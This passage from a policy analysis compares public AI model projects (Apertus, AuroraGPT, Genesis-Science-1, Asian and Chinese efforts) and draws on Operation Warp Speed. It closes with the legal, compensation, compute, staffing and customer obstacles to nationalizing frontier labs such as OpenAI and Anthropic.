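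Spending on the final training run doesn't explain the difference either. DeepSeek put the cost of its run at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the 6 million chip-hours that Apertus used would cost $12 million. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments, and DeepSeek had probably run many more experiments.

The Swiss team accepted limits that companies mostly ignore. It used only openly available data and removed text from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it, including text collected before the request. The training text covered more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. The team also changed the training method to keep the model from memorizing passages word for word. It had not yet trained the model by having it practice on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, a kind of reinforcement learning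 that most competing models had received.

These choices account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, also has fully public training data, and it scored 77.9%. But OLMo 2 concentrates on English, and Apertus scored slightly higher on a multilingual version of the exam, 62.7% to 61.3%. Llama scored 77.8% on that version, so Apertus's attention to other languages can't explain why it trails Llama.

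Inexperience with large training runs may be another reason. The Swiss team also trained a version of Apertus with 8 billion parameters. Before any later training, this smaller model scored within two points of Meta's equivalent on MMLU. But the larger Apertus scored only 3.6 points higher than the smaller one, compared with a 12.5-point difference between Meta's two models, so the Swiss team fell behind mainly when it scaled up.

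Apertus was the largest job that Alps had run, and the machine caused problems too. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that they had to fix a faulty chip driver, operating system crashes and slow file storage before the training speed became steady. They estimated that the team could train such a model in about 90 days once everything worked. A government project would have some of these problems on its first large run, but fewer by its third or fourth.

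Apertus achieved some of its developers' aims. It scored highest among the models in its comparison on a multilingual test of common sense, ahead of models from Meta and Alibaba. A year after its release, people had downloaded it more than four million times (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*), but weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive.

The newer version, Apertus 1.5, can reason at length and accept input other than text, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page. In September 2026, the Swiss company Proton added it to its Lumo assistant. This let the researchers learn directly from everyday use for the first time, according to *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026). OpenAI has had that kind of feedback from millions of people since 2022.

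### The Department of Energy's models

The United States has far larger public computers than Switzerland but has trained much smaller models on them. Argonne National Laboratory's AuroraGPT was first planned as a model with one trillion parameters, TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported. At the time, training could use only 256 of the roughly 10,000 nodes that make up the Aurora supercomputer. Argonne's *AuroraGPT* page later gave a target of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, but the model it shows in training has 7 billion.

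In theory, all of Aurora could complete that training run in a few hours. The project had a small budget, since Argonne paid for it from internal research funds, and its goal was a scientific assistant. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) lists about 30 models that Argonne offered its researchers in September 2025, including several versions of the laboratory's own model. Others came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, and one had 405 billion parameters. Argonne's researchers could therefore use company models much larger than the laboratory's own on its machines.

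An Intel team has shown that Aurora could support larger runs. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 67.0% on nine tests, against 68.5% for a similar model from the Allen Institute. They also ran a 220-billion-parameter model on almost a tenth of the machine, with about 90% of the efficiency they had on a much smaller part of it. However, they stopped training that model after 100 billion tokens, too few to make it useful.

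For the Genesis Mission, the department has turned to companies for models. In May 2026, the startup Reflection AI agreed to provide models to the national laboratories (Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026)). In July, the department and another startup, Arcee AI, announced Genesis-Science-1, a scientific model with about a trillion parameters that outsiders will be able to download. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), it will be the first in a series of open models for science.

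Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) explains that Arcee found the computers and will train the model, while government scientists choose the problems, supply data and judge the results. The government owns three of the world's fastest supercomputers but is relying on a startup for compute. Arcee had experience that the laboratories lacked. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1*, the company worked its way up to a 400-billion-parameter model in six months. Argonne had once planned to make AuroraGPT that size.

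Genesis-Science-1 was due before the end of 2026 and does not seem to have come out by early December. A good result would show that the department can be a useful partner. It would be much weaker evidence about a government-run project, since a company controls the training.

### Other public models in Europe and Asia

Most other European public models are small. In the Swiss team's tests, a preview of the EU-funded EuroLLM-22B scored 65.3% on MMLU. Spain's Salamandra and Germany's Teuken, with 7 billion parameters each, scored about 50%. A larger European effort, OpenEuroLLM, started in February 2025 with a total budget of €37.4 million, which an Apollo-sized project would spend in about three hours.

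Asian governments have increasingly worked through companies or built on companies' models. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI program released a version of its Southeast Asian model, SEA-LION, built on Alibaba's Qwen. In India, BharatGen, a publicly funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented a 17-billion-parameter model for Indian languages in February 2026. The Indian government also gave the startup Sarvam access to chips.

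In August 2025, South Korea chose five company-led teams to compete at building AI models from scratch, and offered them chips and data. It eliminated two in January 2026, including one led by Naver, the country's largest internet company. By then LG, which survived the first round, had built a model with 236 billion parameters. A government can get a large model within months this way and drop weak teams early. But the companies run the work and keep the models, so the South Korean government is sponsoring AI development rather than doing it itself.

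### China's institutes and companies

China's government can direct money, land and electricity to favored projects, which could help a state laboratory succeed. For a time, its public institutes led. In June 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the national science ministry support, presented WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 had, though WuDao 2.0 used only a fraction of them for each token. That year, Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state institute in Shenzhen, helped Huawei train a 200-billion-parameter model on Huawei's own chips. The laboratory later trained another model of the same size.

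None of these models became widely used, and companies soon overtook the institutes. Arcee, which competes with China's open models, calls DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax and GLM excellent, and all five come from companies. In China too, a public scientific laboratory found it easier to start from a company's work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute, used Alibaba's Qwen3 as the base for its large scientific model in July 2025.

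The institutes still helped the companies succeed. Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, had worked on WuDao. Zhipu AI, which makes GLM, grew out of Tsinghua University, and its founders also played a large part in WuDao. Once the technology became valuable, many of the people who understood it best left for companies that could offer them shares and more chips.

The companies depend on the state to different degrees. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for the work that made it famous. Moonshot raised most of its early money from venture capital firms and technology companies such as Alibaba. Alibaba pays for Qwen with money from its shopping and cloud businesses. Zhipu has had much more direct help from the state, including investments from funds owned by several Chinese cities.

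The Chinese companies all benefit from indirect government support. Cities have given them vouchers toward the cost of computing, and some provinces offer data centers cheap electricity. In May 2024, the national government set up a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for the chip industry. But company managers decide what to train, so this resembles industrial policy more than a government-run AI project.

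The comparison with the institutes counts somewhat against state laboratories, because the institutes and the private companies work in the same country under the same laws. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the government seems never to have given the Beijing academy or Peng Cheng a budget close to Alibaba's, and it had little reason to once private companies were doing well.

### What a fair test would need

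No government has tried to build the world's best model with a budget large enough for that goal. Falcon was the most serious attempt among these projects, and it ended after one large model. The American, Swiss and other European projects mostly aimed for scientific tools, openness or better coverage of local languages. Their results are weak evidence of what a state could do with an Apollo-sized budget, which would pay for a training run like Apertus's every hour.

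A fair test would give a public team the same goal as a frontier lab and enough compute for hundreds of experiments before its main training run. The team would also need people who had trained large models before, some freedom to choose its data, and users whose reactions it could learn from. It would have to train several generations of models, since first attempts go badly for companies too. Outside testers would compare each model with the best private one available on the day of its release.

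The Department of Energy could run a cheaper version of this test now. It could ask a laboratory to match DeepSeek-V3 with the same amount of compute, without any requirement to make the model scientific or multilingual. By the method used earlier for El Capitan, that run would take

3.3 × 10^24 / (44,600 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 185,000 seconds,

or about two days. With experiments, failures and later training, it might take a few months on part of the machine. A model that matched DeepSeek's would be two years behind the frontier, but it would suggest that a public team mainly lacked compute. If the model scored 20 points lower, as Apertus did, the government would need experienced people from the companies before it needed more chips.

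## What does Operation Warp Speed show about speeding up AI?

In 2020, the US government sped up the development and production of Covid vaccines by paying companies that already had experienced staff. It announced the program, Operation Warp Speed, on 15 May, and nurses gave the first authorized doses on 14 December. Some people who want the government to do more in AI cite this as proof that it can move quickly. The strength of the comparison depends on how much of the speed came from the government, and on whether AI companies lack what the vaccine companies lacked.

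### How the program worked

Warp Speed was a partnership between the health and defense departments. It aimed to deliver 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021, according to the official fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), led the scientific work, and Gustave Perna, an Army general, ran operations.

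According to NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021), Slaoui's team started with about 100 possible vaccines, then cut the list to 14 and later to eight. It eventually backed six. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, lists the selection criteria in its *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). A vaccine needed promising early data, a realistic chance of starting a large trial between July and November 2020, and a production process that could yield more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

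The six vaccines used three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca delivered similar instructions inside a disabled cold virus. Novavax and Sanofi-GSK used the viral protein itself.

D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues (2024), in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, use a model of 20 vaccines to show why this variety helped. The four strongest candidates each had a 28.8% chance of success. If their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would work would be

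1 − (1 − 0.288)^4 ≈ 74%.

But three of the four vaccines used the same technology and could all fail for the same reason, so the chance that at least one would succeed was only 63.1%. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raised that chance to 65.8%, even though the mRNA vaccine was less likely to succeed (21.6%) than the one it replaced.

Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) gives the sums up to March 2021.

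| Company | Purchases | Doses | Separate development money | First US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | $5.97 billion | 300 million | none | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | $4.94 billion | 300 million | $954 million | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1 billion | 100 million | $456 million | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | 100 million | none listed | July 2022 |
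| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | 300 million | none listed | never |
| Sanofi/GSK | $2.04 billion | 100 million | $31 million | never |

The contracts add up to about $18.2 billion for 1.2 billion doses. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), every company except Pfizer received some development money, so the purchase sums for Novavax and AstraZeneca probably include some of that money. Estimates of the program's total cost run as high as $30 billion, depending on what they include.

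The military did much of the buying. About $8.8 billion of the $13 billion committed by the end of 2020 went through other transaction agreements rather than ordinary contracts. By December, officials had given 18 supply contracts priority status under the Defense Production Act. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians. According to D'Souza and colleagues, Slaoui and Perna could make most decisions without asking anyone's permission.

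### Paying for success and paying for attempts

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if it meets a standard. In Pfizer's first contract, the government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, or $19.50 a dose, but only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine. Economists call this pull funding because it rewards success, whereas grants, or push funding, pay for the attempt whether or not it works.

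D’Souza and colleagues show with a simple example why a government might want both. Suppose two vaccines each cost $1 billion to develop, and one has a 50% chance of success and the other 10%. The weaker company will join only if success would earn it

$1 billion / 0.1 = $10 billion.

If the government has to offer both companies the same reward, it should expect to pay

(0.5 + 0.1) × $10 billion = $6 billion.

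Paying both companies' development costs directly would take only $2 billion. However, a company with a grant may inflate its costs or spend the money on a pet project. D’Souza and colleagues cite a proposal to cover about 85% of a company's costs with push funding and use pull funding for the rest.

Warp Speed also paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. A drug company normally waits for approval before spending heavily on production, since a failed product would leave it with a useless factory. The government took on that risk because each month of the pandemic cost the country far more than a factory. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that getting the program's production capacity three months earlier was worth $390 billion to the United States.

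### From launch to authorization

The main events of 2020 were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic code |
| March | Moderna starts the first human trial |
| April | BioNTech and Pfizer start theirs |
| 15 May | The White House announces Warp Speed |
| 22 July | The government orders 100 million doses from Pfizer |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer start their final trials |
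| November | Both companies announce that their vaccines work |
| 11 and 18 December | The FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine, then Moderna's |

A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more. Companies test it on small groups, then larger ones, and stop to study the results before each new phase, because every phase costs more than the last and most vaccines fail. In 2020 they overlapped the phases. One company told GAO that it reviewed its second-phase results for three weeks before starting the third phase, instead of the usual six months. The companies also reused safety data from earlier vaccines built with the same technology, and the FDA wrote one guidance document in two weeks instead of the usual year.

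The pandemic also shortened the trials. Researchers can judge whether a vaccine works only after enough volunteers have caught the disease, and infections were rising fast that autumn.

### What would have happened anyway?

The first American authorization of a Covid vaccine came eleven months after the virus's genetic code was published, and Warp Speed existed for only the last seven of those months. The health department had awarded money to Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and Sanofi in March and April, before the program began, though GAO counts those awards as part of it.

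The science behind the vaccines was much older than the program. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who supported the program from the start, stresses in Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (2022) that it made no scientific discoveries. He notes that BioNTech hired Katalin Karikó, one of the pioneers of mRNA, when she could not get university or government funding. D’Souza and colleagues give public money more credit, because government-funded research in the previous decade had covered coronaviruses and ways to deliver mRNA. But that was slow, ordinary science funding, and a crash program couldn't have replaced it.

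Other countries had vaccines at about the same time. Britain authorized Pfizer's on 2 December, nine days before the United States. On 30 December it authorized AstraZeneca's, which Oxford University had developed with British government support. Russia and China were already using their own. A working vaccine would therefore very probably have existed by early 2021 without Warp Speed. The program mainly gave Americans many more doses in the months that followed and helped smaller companies such as Moderna run large trials and expand production.

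One study estimates that the vaccines the program funded prevented 235,000 American deaths in their first ten months. Only part of that benefit is due to Warp Speed, since some of the vaccines would have arrived without it.

### Pfizer, which refused the development money

A strong company could work with the program while staying largely outside it, as Pfizer did. "I wanted to liberate our scientists from any bureaucracy," said its chief executive, Albert Bourla, quoted in The Week's *Pfizer's head of vaccine development notes 'we have never taken any money'*. According to PolitiFact, he said the company had invested at least $1.5 billion of its own money. Its partner BioNTech did take public money, but from the German government, Fortune (2020) reported.

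Pfizer did accept the government's order for 100 million doses. The Dispatch's *Does Operation Warp Speed Deserve Credit for Pfizer’s Success* cites the policy analyst James Capretta, who argued that the order helped the company take on the risk. It probably did, but Pfizer's vaccine had been in human trials for almost three months when the order came, and Britain had ordered 30 million doses two days earlier. Pfizer also got authorization a week before Moderna, which had received nearly $1 billion for development. A company with Pfizer's resources evidently didn't need federal research money to be fast. Moderna had never brought a product to market and would have found it much harder to pay for large trials and factories by itself.

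The arrangement worked less well for production. The other five companies let officials into their factories to watch for problems. Pfizer gave them less access, and NPR reports that officials visited its main vaccine plant, in Michigan, three times. On 9 November, Pfizer halved its worldwide vaccine forecast for the year. The next day, the health secretary, Alex Azar, said on television that the company would deliver about 20 million doses a month from the end of November. It delivered 16 million doses to the United States by the end of December, though its contract called for 40 million.

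Officials could do little about Pfizer's late deliveries. The delivery dates were only estimates, and the contract gave the government no specific right to check the reasons for a delay. Officials also couldn't refuse late doses, because no other company had an authorized vaccine. Pfizer denied hiding anything and said it had kept officials informed throughout.

Relations improved in late December, when the government needed more doses and Pfizer needed supplies. The government ordered another 100 million doses and agreed to use its priority powers to help Pfizer get what it needed. Slaoui said that a company asking for such help lets the government "reach into whatever you're manufacturing", according to Fortune (2020). Bourla later suggested that officials had been slow to clear obstacles for Pfizer because it had stayed independent, according to Citeline's *Pfizer’s Arms-Length Attitude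 Toward Operation Warp Speed*. By mid-July 2021, Pfizer had supplied 300 million doses.

A rich AI company could bargain in the same way. Google could sell computing power or models to a government program while keeping government inspectors out, and officials might learn about delays too late to plan around them. The government would have more influence over a smaller lab that needed its money.

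### The Emergent factory and the slow rollout

The program's worst manufacturing failure was at Emergent BioSolutions' factory in Baltimore. In April 2020, federal inspectors found poor training and inadequate protection against contamination there, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis report *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). In May, the government awarded Emergent $628 million to help produce the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at the factory. Despite the inspectors' findings, the company signed contracts with both vaccine makers.

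In March 2021, Emergent told the government that it had contaminated millions of doses. Production stopped from April to July, and the government ended the contract in November after paying $330 million. In August 2022, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) put the number of wasted doses at 525 million, far more than Warp Speed's original goal. Democratic staff wrote the subcommittee's May report and had an interest in blaming the Trump administration, but they relied heavily on inspection records and the company's emails.

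Getting vaccines to people also started badly. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then. GAO found that states often didn't know how many doses they would get or when. In December, the program's data system gave some states estimates almost twice as high as their deliveries, and Perna publicly apologized.

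Money for the rollout was late too. Congress provided $8.75 billion for it in late December, after vaccinations had begun (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Earlier Covid laws had given the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention $6.5 billion, but that was for the general response to the virus. The pace of vaccination then improved quickly, and by 27 March 2021 health workers had given almost 148 million doses.

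### Proposals for an AI version

Sebastien Laye borrows the program's name in a July 2025 Washington Examiner article. He wants the government to aim for an automated AI researcher that could make ten years of progress in one. The government would define the goal and the tests for it, fund a few ambitious projects at startups and public laboratories, and coordinate computing power. It would also protect the companies from spies and form partnerships with allies. Laye gives no budget and doesn't propose an advance purchase, the part of Warp Speed that even Pfizer accepted.

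Laye was certain that such an effort would succeed within a year, but the government didn't try it, so his prediction is untested. Private labs have moved some way toward his goal, but the doubled pace of improvement that METR found at Anthropic is far from tenfold.

The columnist Josh Tyrangiel wanted a program like Operation Warp Speed for using AI in government. According to The National Pulse's *WaPo*, a critical summary on a right-wing news site, he argued in the *Washington Post* that AI could transform whole agencies, including the tax service. The program would buy AI tools, so it could rely on models that companies already sell.

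Other proposals have similar aims without copying the program. IFP, the Washington think tank where D'Souza and Alec Stapp worked when they coauthored the Warp Speed paper, asked the government in 2025 to speed up data center construction and fund "moonshots" on AI reliability and security. The Foundation for American Innovation published Samuel Hammond's call for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", which would bring the leading companies together under government coordination. His plan involves more state control than Warp Speed did, because it also calls for government-owned data centers where companies would train and test their riskiest models.

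### Comparing vaccines with frontier AI

D'Souza and colleagues list five conditions for a program like Warp Speed. The problem should be nationally important, be urgent, require unusual coordination across the government, have a well-defined technical goal, and be one that the commercial market can't solve alone. Many supporters of a government AI project would say that AI meets the first three conditions, but AI fits the last two much less well.

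| | Covid vaccines in 2020 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 300 million doses of a working vaccine | No agreed definition of AGI |
| Finish line | FDA authorization | None, since each model soon has a successor |
| Science | Known methods, close to practical use | Known methods for larger models, but no proven route to AGI |
| Private money | Too little to build factories before approval | About $210 billion a quarter from four companies |
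| Main shortages | Factory space, supplies, trained staff | Power, memory, chip packaging, top researchers |

The vaccine makers knew in advance what they had to prove. In June 2020, the FDA said it expected a vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases. Pfizer then gave about half of its roughly 43,000 volunteers the vaccine and the rest a placebo. Eight people in the vaccine group caught Covid, compared with 162 in the placebo group:

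1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%.

AI has no comparable test. A government could contract for a model that passes certain exams, but a company might train for those exams without producing the general ability officials wanted. A better model might also be publicly available by the time the company delivered its own. Laye's goal is even harder to put in a contract, because someone would have to measure how fast research would have gone without AI.

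A government could buy more computing power without defining AGI, and building data centers is a known engineering task, much like expanding a vaccine plant. But companies are already doing this with their own money. The $18.2 billion in vaccine contracts would cover about eight days of the four largest technology companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026. Those companies also build data centers before they know how good the next models will be, so they already take the kind of risk that Warp Speed had to take for vaccine makers.

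D'Souza and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Alzheimer's disease. A cure would save enormous numbers of people from suffering, but they see no need for a full Warp Speed program because a cure would also make its inventor very rich. The same reasoning may apply to frontier AI, which also has paying customers.

The best objection to this comparison is that private spending on AI could still be too low for national security, because customers pay labs for useful software, not for keeping the United States ahead of China. If so, the government could add money, but it would first have to show that labs need more money rather than more chips and electricity. Warp Speed offers little guidance on that because its companies faced a different shortage.

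Warp Speed's variety of vaccines is also a reason not to put all the AI labs into one project. The government backed six vaccines because it couldn't tell which would succeed, and two of them never reached Americans. D'Souza and colleagues add that competing researchers tend to crowd into the most promising approaches and neglect others. In AI, private labs have put most of their money into similar large models. A public program might accomplish more by funding a few unusual approaches than by building another similar model.

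### Where the model could still help

Electrical equipment is a good candidate for the kind of purchase guarantee Operation Warp Speed used. Factories that make transformers and gas turbines need years to expand, and their owners may fear that the AI boom will end first. The government could promise to buy a set number of transformers at a set price if other customers disappeared. Transformers are easy to specify, and electric utilities could use them even if AI demand fell. Tabarrok has also suggested another Warp Speed for the power grid, but to protect it from solar storms.

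Purchase contracts also suit security against foreign spies, because a lab bears the full cost of protecting its models while the whole country shares the harm if China steals them. The government could pay companies for data centers that withstand repeated break-in attempts by government experts. Such tests can't prove that a site will stay secure, but they would give the government a clear standard for payment.

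Safety research also benefits the public more than the lab that does it, because a lab that learns how to make AI more reliable helps its competitors' customers as well as its own. Carbon removal, which D’Souza and colleagues consider a better candidate for a Warp Speed program than Alzheimer's, is a more extreme case, since almost all of its benefit goes to people who haven't paid for it. But a ton of carbon is easy to count, whereas researchers don't agree on how to test whether a very capable AI is safe. So for now, grants for several lines of research would make more sense than a large prize.

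Advance purchases could also work for public uses of AI with clear results. For example, the government could promise to pay a fixed amount for each security flaw that a company's AI finds and repairs in the software of hospitals and water utilities, once the repair is verified. Several companies could compete, and the government would pay nothing for tools that failed. The government would still need its own inspectors, as Emergent's customers learned.

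### A government-run project or support for private companies?

Warp Speed is a precedent for supporting private companies. The government chose which vaccines to back, paid for much of the work, helped with supplies and bought the doses. The companies did the research, ran the factories or hired others to run them, and sold vaccines to other countries. Pfizer kept almost all the rights to its inventions.

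The program's planners did model it on the Manhattan Project, which the government ran. They put a scientist and a general in charge and had several technologies developed at once. Officials also worked inside the factories of the companies they funded and insisted on comparable trials, which gave them some control over the companies. In AI, arrangements like these would be a form of soft nationalization. But in 2020 the government owned only the vaccine doses it had bought, whereas in the Manhattan Project it owned the bombs and the plutonium works at Hanford.

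Warp Speed also lasted less than a year. Slaoui left in early 2021, and the work soon returned to ordinary agencies, which D'Souza and colleagues say struggled to coordinate vaccines for new variants. IFP cautions that Warp Speed's approach isn't a universal solution. A frontier AI project would have to develop one model after another for years, so the nuclear weapons laboratories, which the government has kept going since the 1940s, are better evidence for a state-run project.

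## What would it take to turn private labs into a government project?

Operation Warp Speed left its companies in private hands. To take over and run OpenAI or Anthropic, the government would need legal authority and money to compensate the owners. It would also have to keep the lab's computers, staff and customers while changing its security and management. Most of this would happen at the same time, and trouble with any part could delay the research.

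### Legal authority

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government can take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Courts interpret public use broadly, so a national defense project would almost certainly qualify. They would almost certainly reject Spencer Ackerman's plan to pay the owners nothing.

The amendment limits takings but doesn't give the president the power to order one. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and 55 days after the order the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. In a separate opinion that later courts have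 often followed, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is strongest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

The Defense Production Act allowed some seizures in 1952, but Truman's lawyers considered its procedure too slow and didn't use it. Congress let that power expire the following year. A president who relied on the Act today would have to stretch its remaining powers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Act, read literally, would let a president control the distribution of computing power so tightly that nobody outside the government project could train a frontier model. That would have much the same effect as nationalization, but she adds that experts dispute whether it is feasible without approval from Congress or the courts.

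Priority orders under the Act are also poorly suited to this. A company can generally refuse an order for something it doesn't normally supply, and frontier labs sell access to their best models, not copies of them. A 1948 military draft law, still in force, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. But Congress wrote it for factories that make "articles or materials", and a lab would argue that those terms don't cover a language model.

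A new law would therefore be the safest route, and probably the fastest once Congress had passed it. If Congress has authorized a taking and the owners can sue for payment, courts generally let the taking go ahead. The government and the owners can then argue over the price for years while the researchers keep working. A seizure without such a law could end like Truman's, with a judge returning the company after two months of confusion.

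The debate in Congress could harm the labs before any takeover. OpenAI needs investors' money to cover its losses, and few people would invest in a company that the government might soon take at a disputed price.

### The compensation bill

Just compensation usually means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Anthropic now has a public share price to start from. Its November offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. With the shares 45% higher on 4 December, it was worth about

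$1.5 trillion × 1.45 ≈ $2.2 trillion.

OpenAI's value is less certain because its shares don't trade publicly. Its unfinished funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Taking both values as they stand, the two labs would cost

$2.2 trillion + $1.25 trillion ≈ $3.4 trillion.

The cost would equal 46% of a year's federal spending, which ran at about $7.4 trillion a year in fiscal 2026. With Anthropic's offer price and OpenAI's valuation from March 2026, the cost would fall to about $2.4 trillion, or 32%.

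The government would probably have to borrow most of this. At an assumed interest rate of 4.5%, borrowing $3.4 trillion would cost about $155 billion a year in interest, on top of any spending on chips and researchers. The interest alone would exceed the annual budget of an Apollo-sized project.

Officials couldn't easily lower the price by frightening investors first. Courts normally try to ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project, although they developed this rule mostly for land. Taking only the models and the code might not save much either, since a lab without them would be worth very little and its owners would claim compensation for the damage to the rest of the business. In 1949, the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay an Omaha laundry for the customers it lost while the Army used its plant.

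In a temporary takeover, the government wouldn't have to buy the shares, but it would owe rent. If a court set the rent at 8% of market value, the two labs would cost about $270 billion a year.

Google DeepMind and xAI would be harder to price because they belong to larger companies and have no shares of their own. A government that wanted every leading American lab would have to separate these two from Alphabet and SpaceX, or take over the parent companies.

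### The computers belong to someone else

Even for $2.2 trillion, the government would get few of the chips that Anthropic uses, because the company rents most of them and its contracts would continue after a takeover. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised at least $276 billion to three cloud companies, with about $121 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it never uses it, but only as the cloud companies deliver it.

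Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took her figure from the October prospectus, while Ortutay counted $900 billion for computing power and infrastructure in November, including $70 billion due within 12 months. If Ortutay is right, the first year's payments would use up more than half of an Apollo-sized budget. Forlini also reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers, so the government would get more hardware if it took over the company later.

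The government would also owe money to its new laboratory's competitors. Google, which trains rival models, would be Anthropic's largest supplier among the three cloud companies. Contracts of this size often let a supplier renegotiate when its customer changes owners. Officials could use priority orders to keep the chips available, but they would still need the Google and Amazon engineers who run the data centers and know their faults.

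If the government canceled the labs' contracts with cloud companies, those companies would have less money to build the next data centers, because they have borrowed against the labs' promised payments. The government would probably have to honor most of the contracts for years, even while it built secure sites of its own.

### Resignations

The government can take a company's property, but it can't make the employees stay. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

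Events at OpenAI in November 2023 suggest that a new management could lose most of a lab's staff within a week. The company's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November. By 20 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and by 22 November he had his job back. The employees had a generous employer waiting and a lot of money at stake in a planned share sale, so their threat doesn't show that they would leave over nationalization.

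A takeover would also remove one of employees' main reasons to stay. They would receive cash for shares they already owned but lose the chance to earn more, unless the government replaced those awards. Matching the average figures given earlier for about 5,300 people at Anthropic and 4,000 at OpenAI would cost roughly $13 billion a year. An Apollo-sized project could afford that, but Congress would have to accept government-funded pay of more than $1 million for thousands of people.

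Even researchers who wanted to stay might have to stop work while they waited for security clearances, and many non-citizens couldn't get one. The effect on research would depend on who left, because a lab can replace an engineer who maintains its servers more easily than the few people who understand why its last large training run almost failed.

If the government took over only one lab, employees who resigned could join another nearby. Taking over every American lab at once would leave those employees fewer places to go, though Google DeepMind's London office and several foreign startups would remain. The government would also have to pay more compensation, and the American labs would no longer compete with each other.

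### Customers at home and abroad

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's November sales add up to an annual rate of about $118 billion, nearly as much as an Apollo-sized budget. That revenue helps pay for the labs' computers. If a quarter of it disappeared, the government would have to find another $30 billion or so a year to keep the labs running as before.

If the government took over a lab, its customers could leave quickly. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic owes cloud companies fixed payments, while its own customers can leave at any time. Some American companies wouldn't want to send their plans or source code to a government laboratory. The project might also drop customers if it needed the chips that serve them for training.

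Foreign customers would have more reason to worry about losing access. The export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using them, according to The Executive Brief's *Commerce can shut Anthropic down*. Legion LegalTech, a Californian software firm, sued because its Canadian developers could no longer use a model it had contracted for (Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*). Canada is a close ally, so friendly governments can't assume a state-run lab would keep serving them.

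Foreign customers might still stay, for lack of a better model. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from technology companies, one think tank predicted that American cloud companies could lose up to $35 billion in three years. Some customers left, but the companies' foreign sales kept growing. Foreign customers would have more reason to distrust a state-owned lab, because the government that ran the spy agencies would also own the company that held their data.

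Nuclear weapons are a worse precedent for allies. Britain had pooled its research with the United States during World War II, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of that cooperation. In January 1947, Britain decided to build its own bomb. Congress could protect allies' access to AI in the law that authorized the takeover, but it would have to do so deliberately.

### Tighter security

Better security is one of the main reasons to nationalize a lab. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a policy institute, that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models unless the government helps them. A government project would probably move its most valuable work to an isolated network, restrict who could see each part of it, and record what those people copied.

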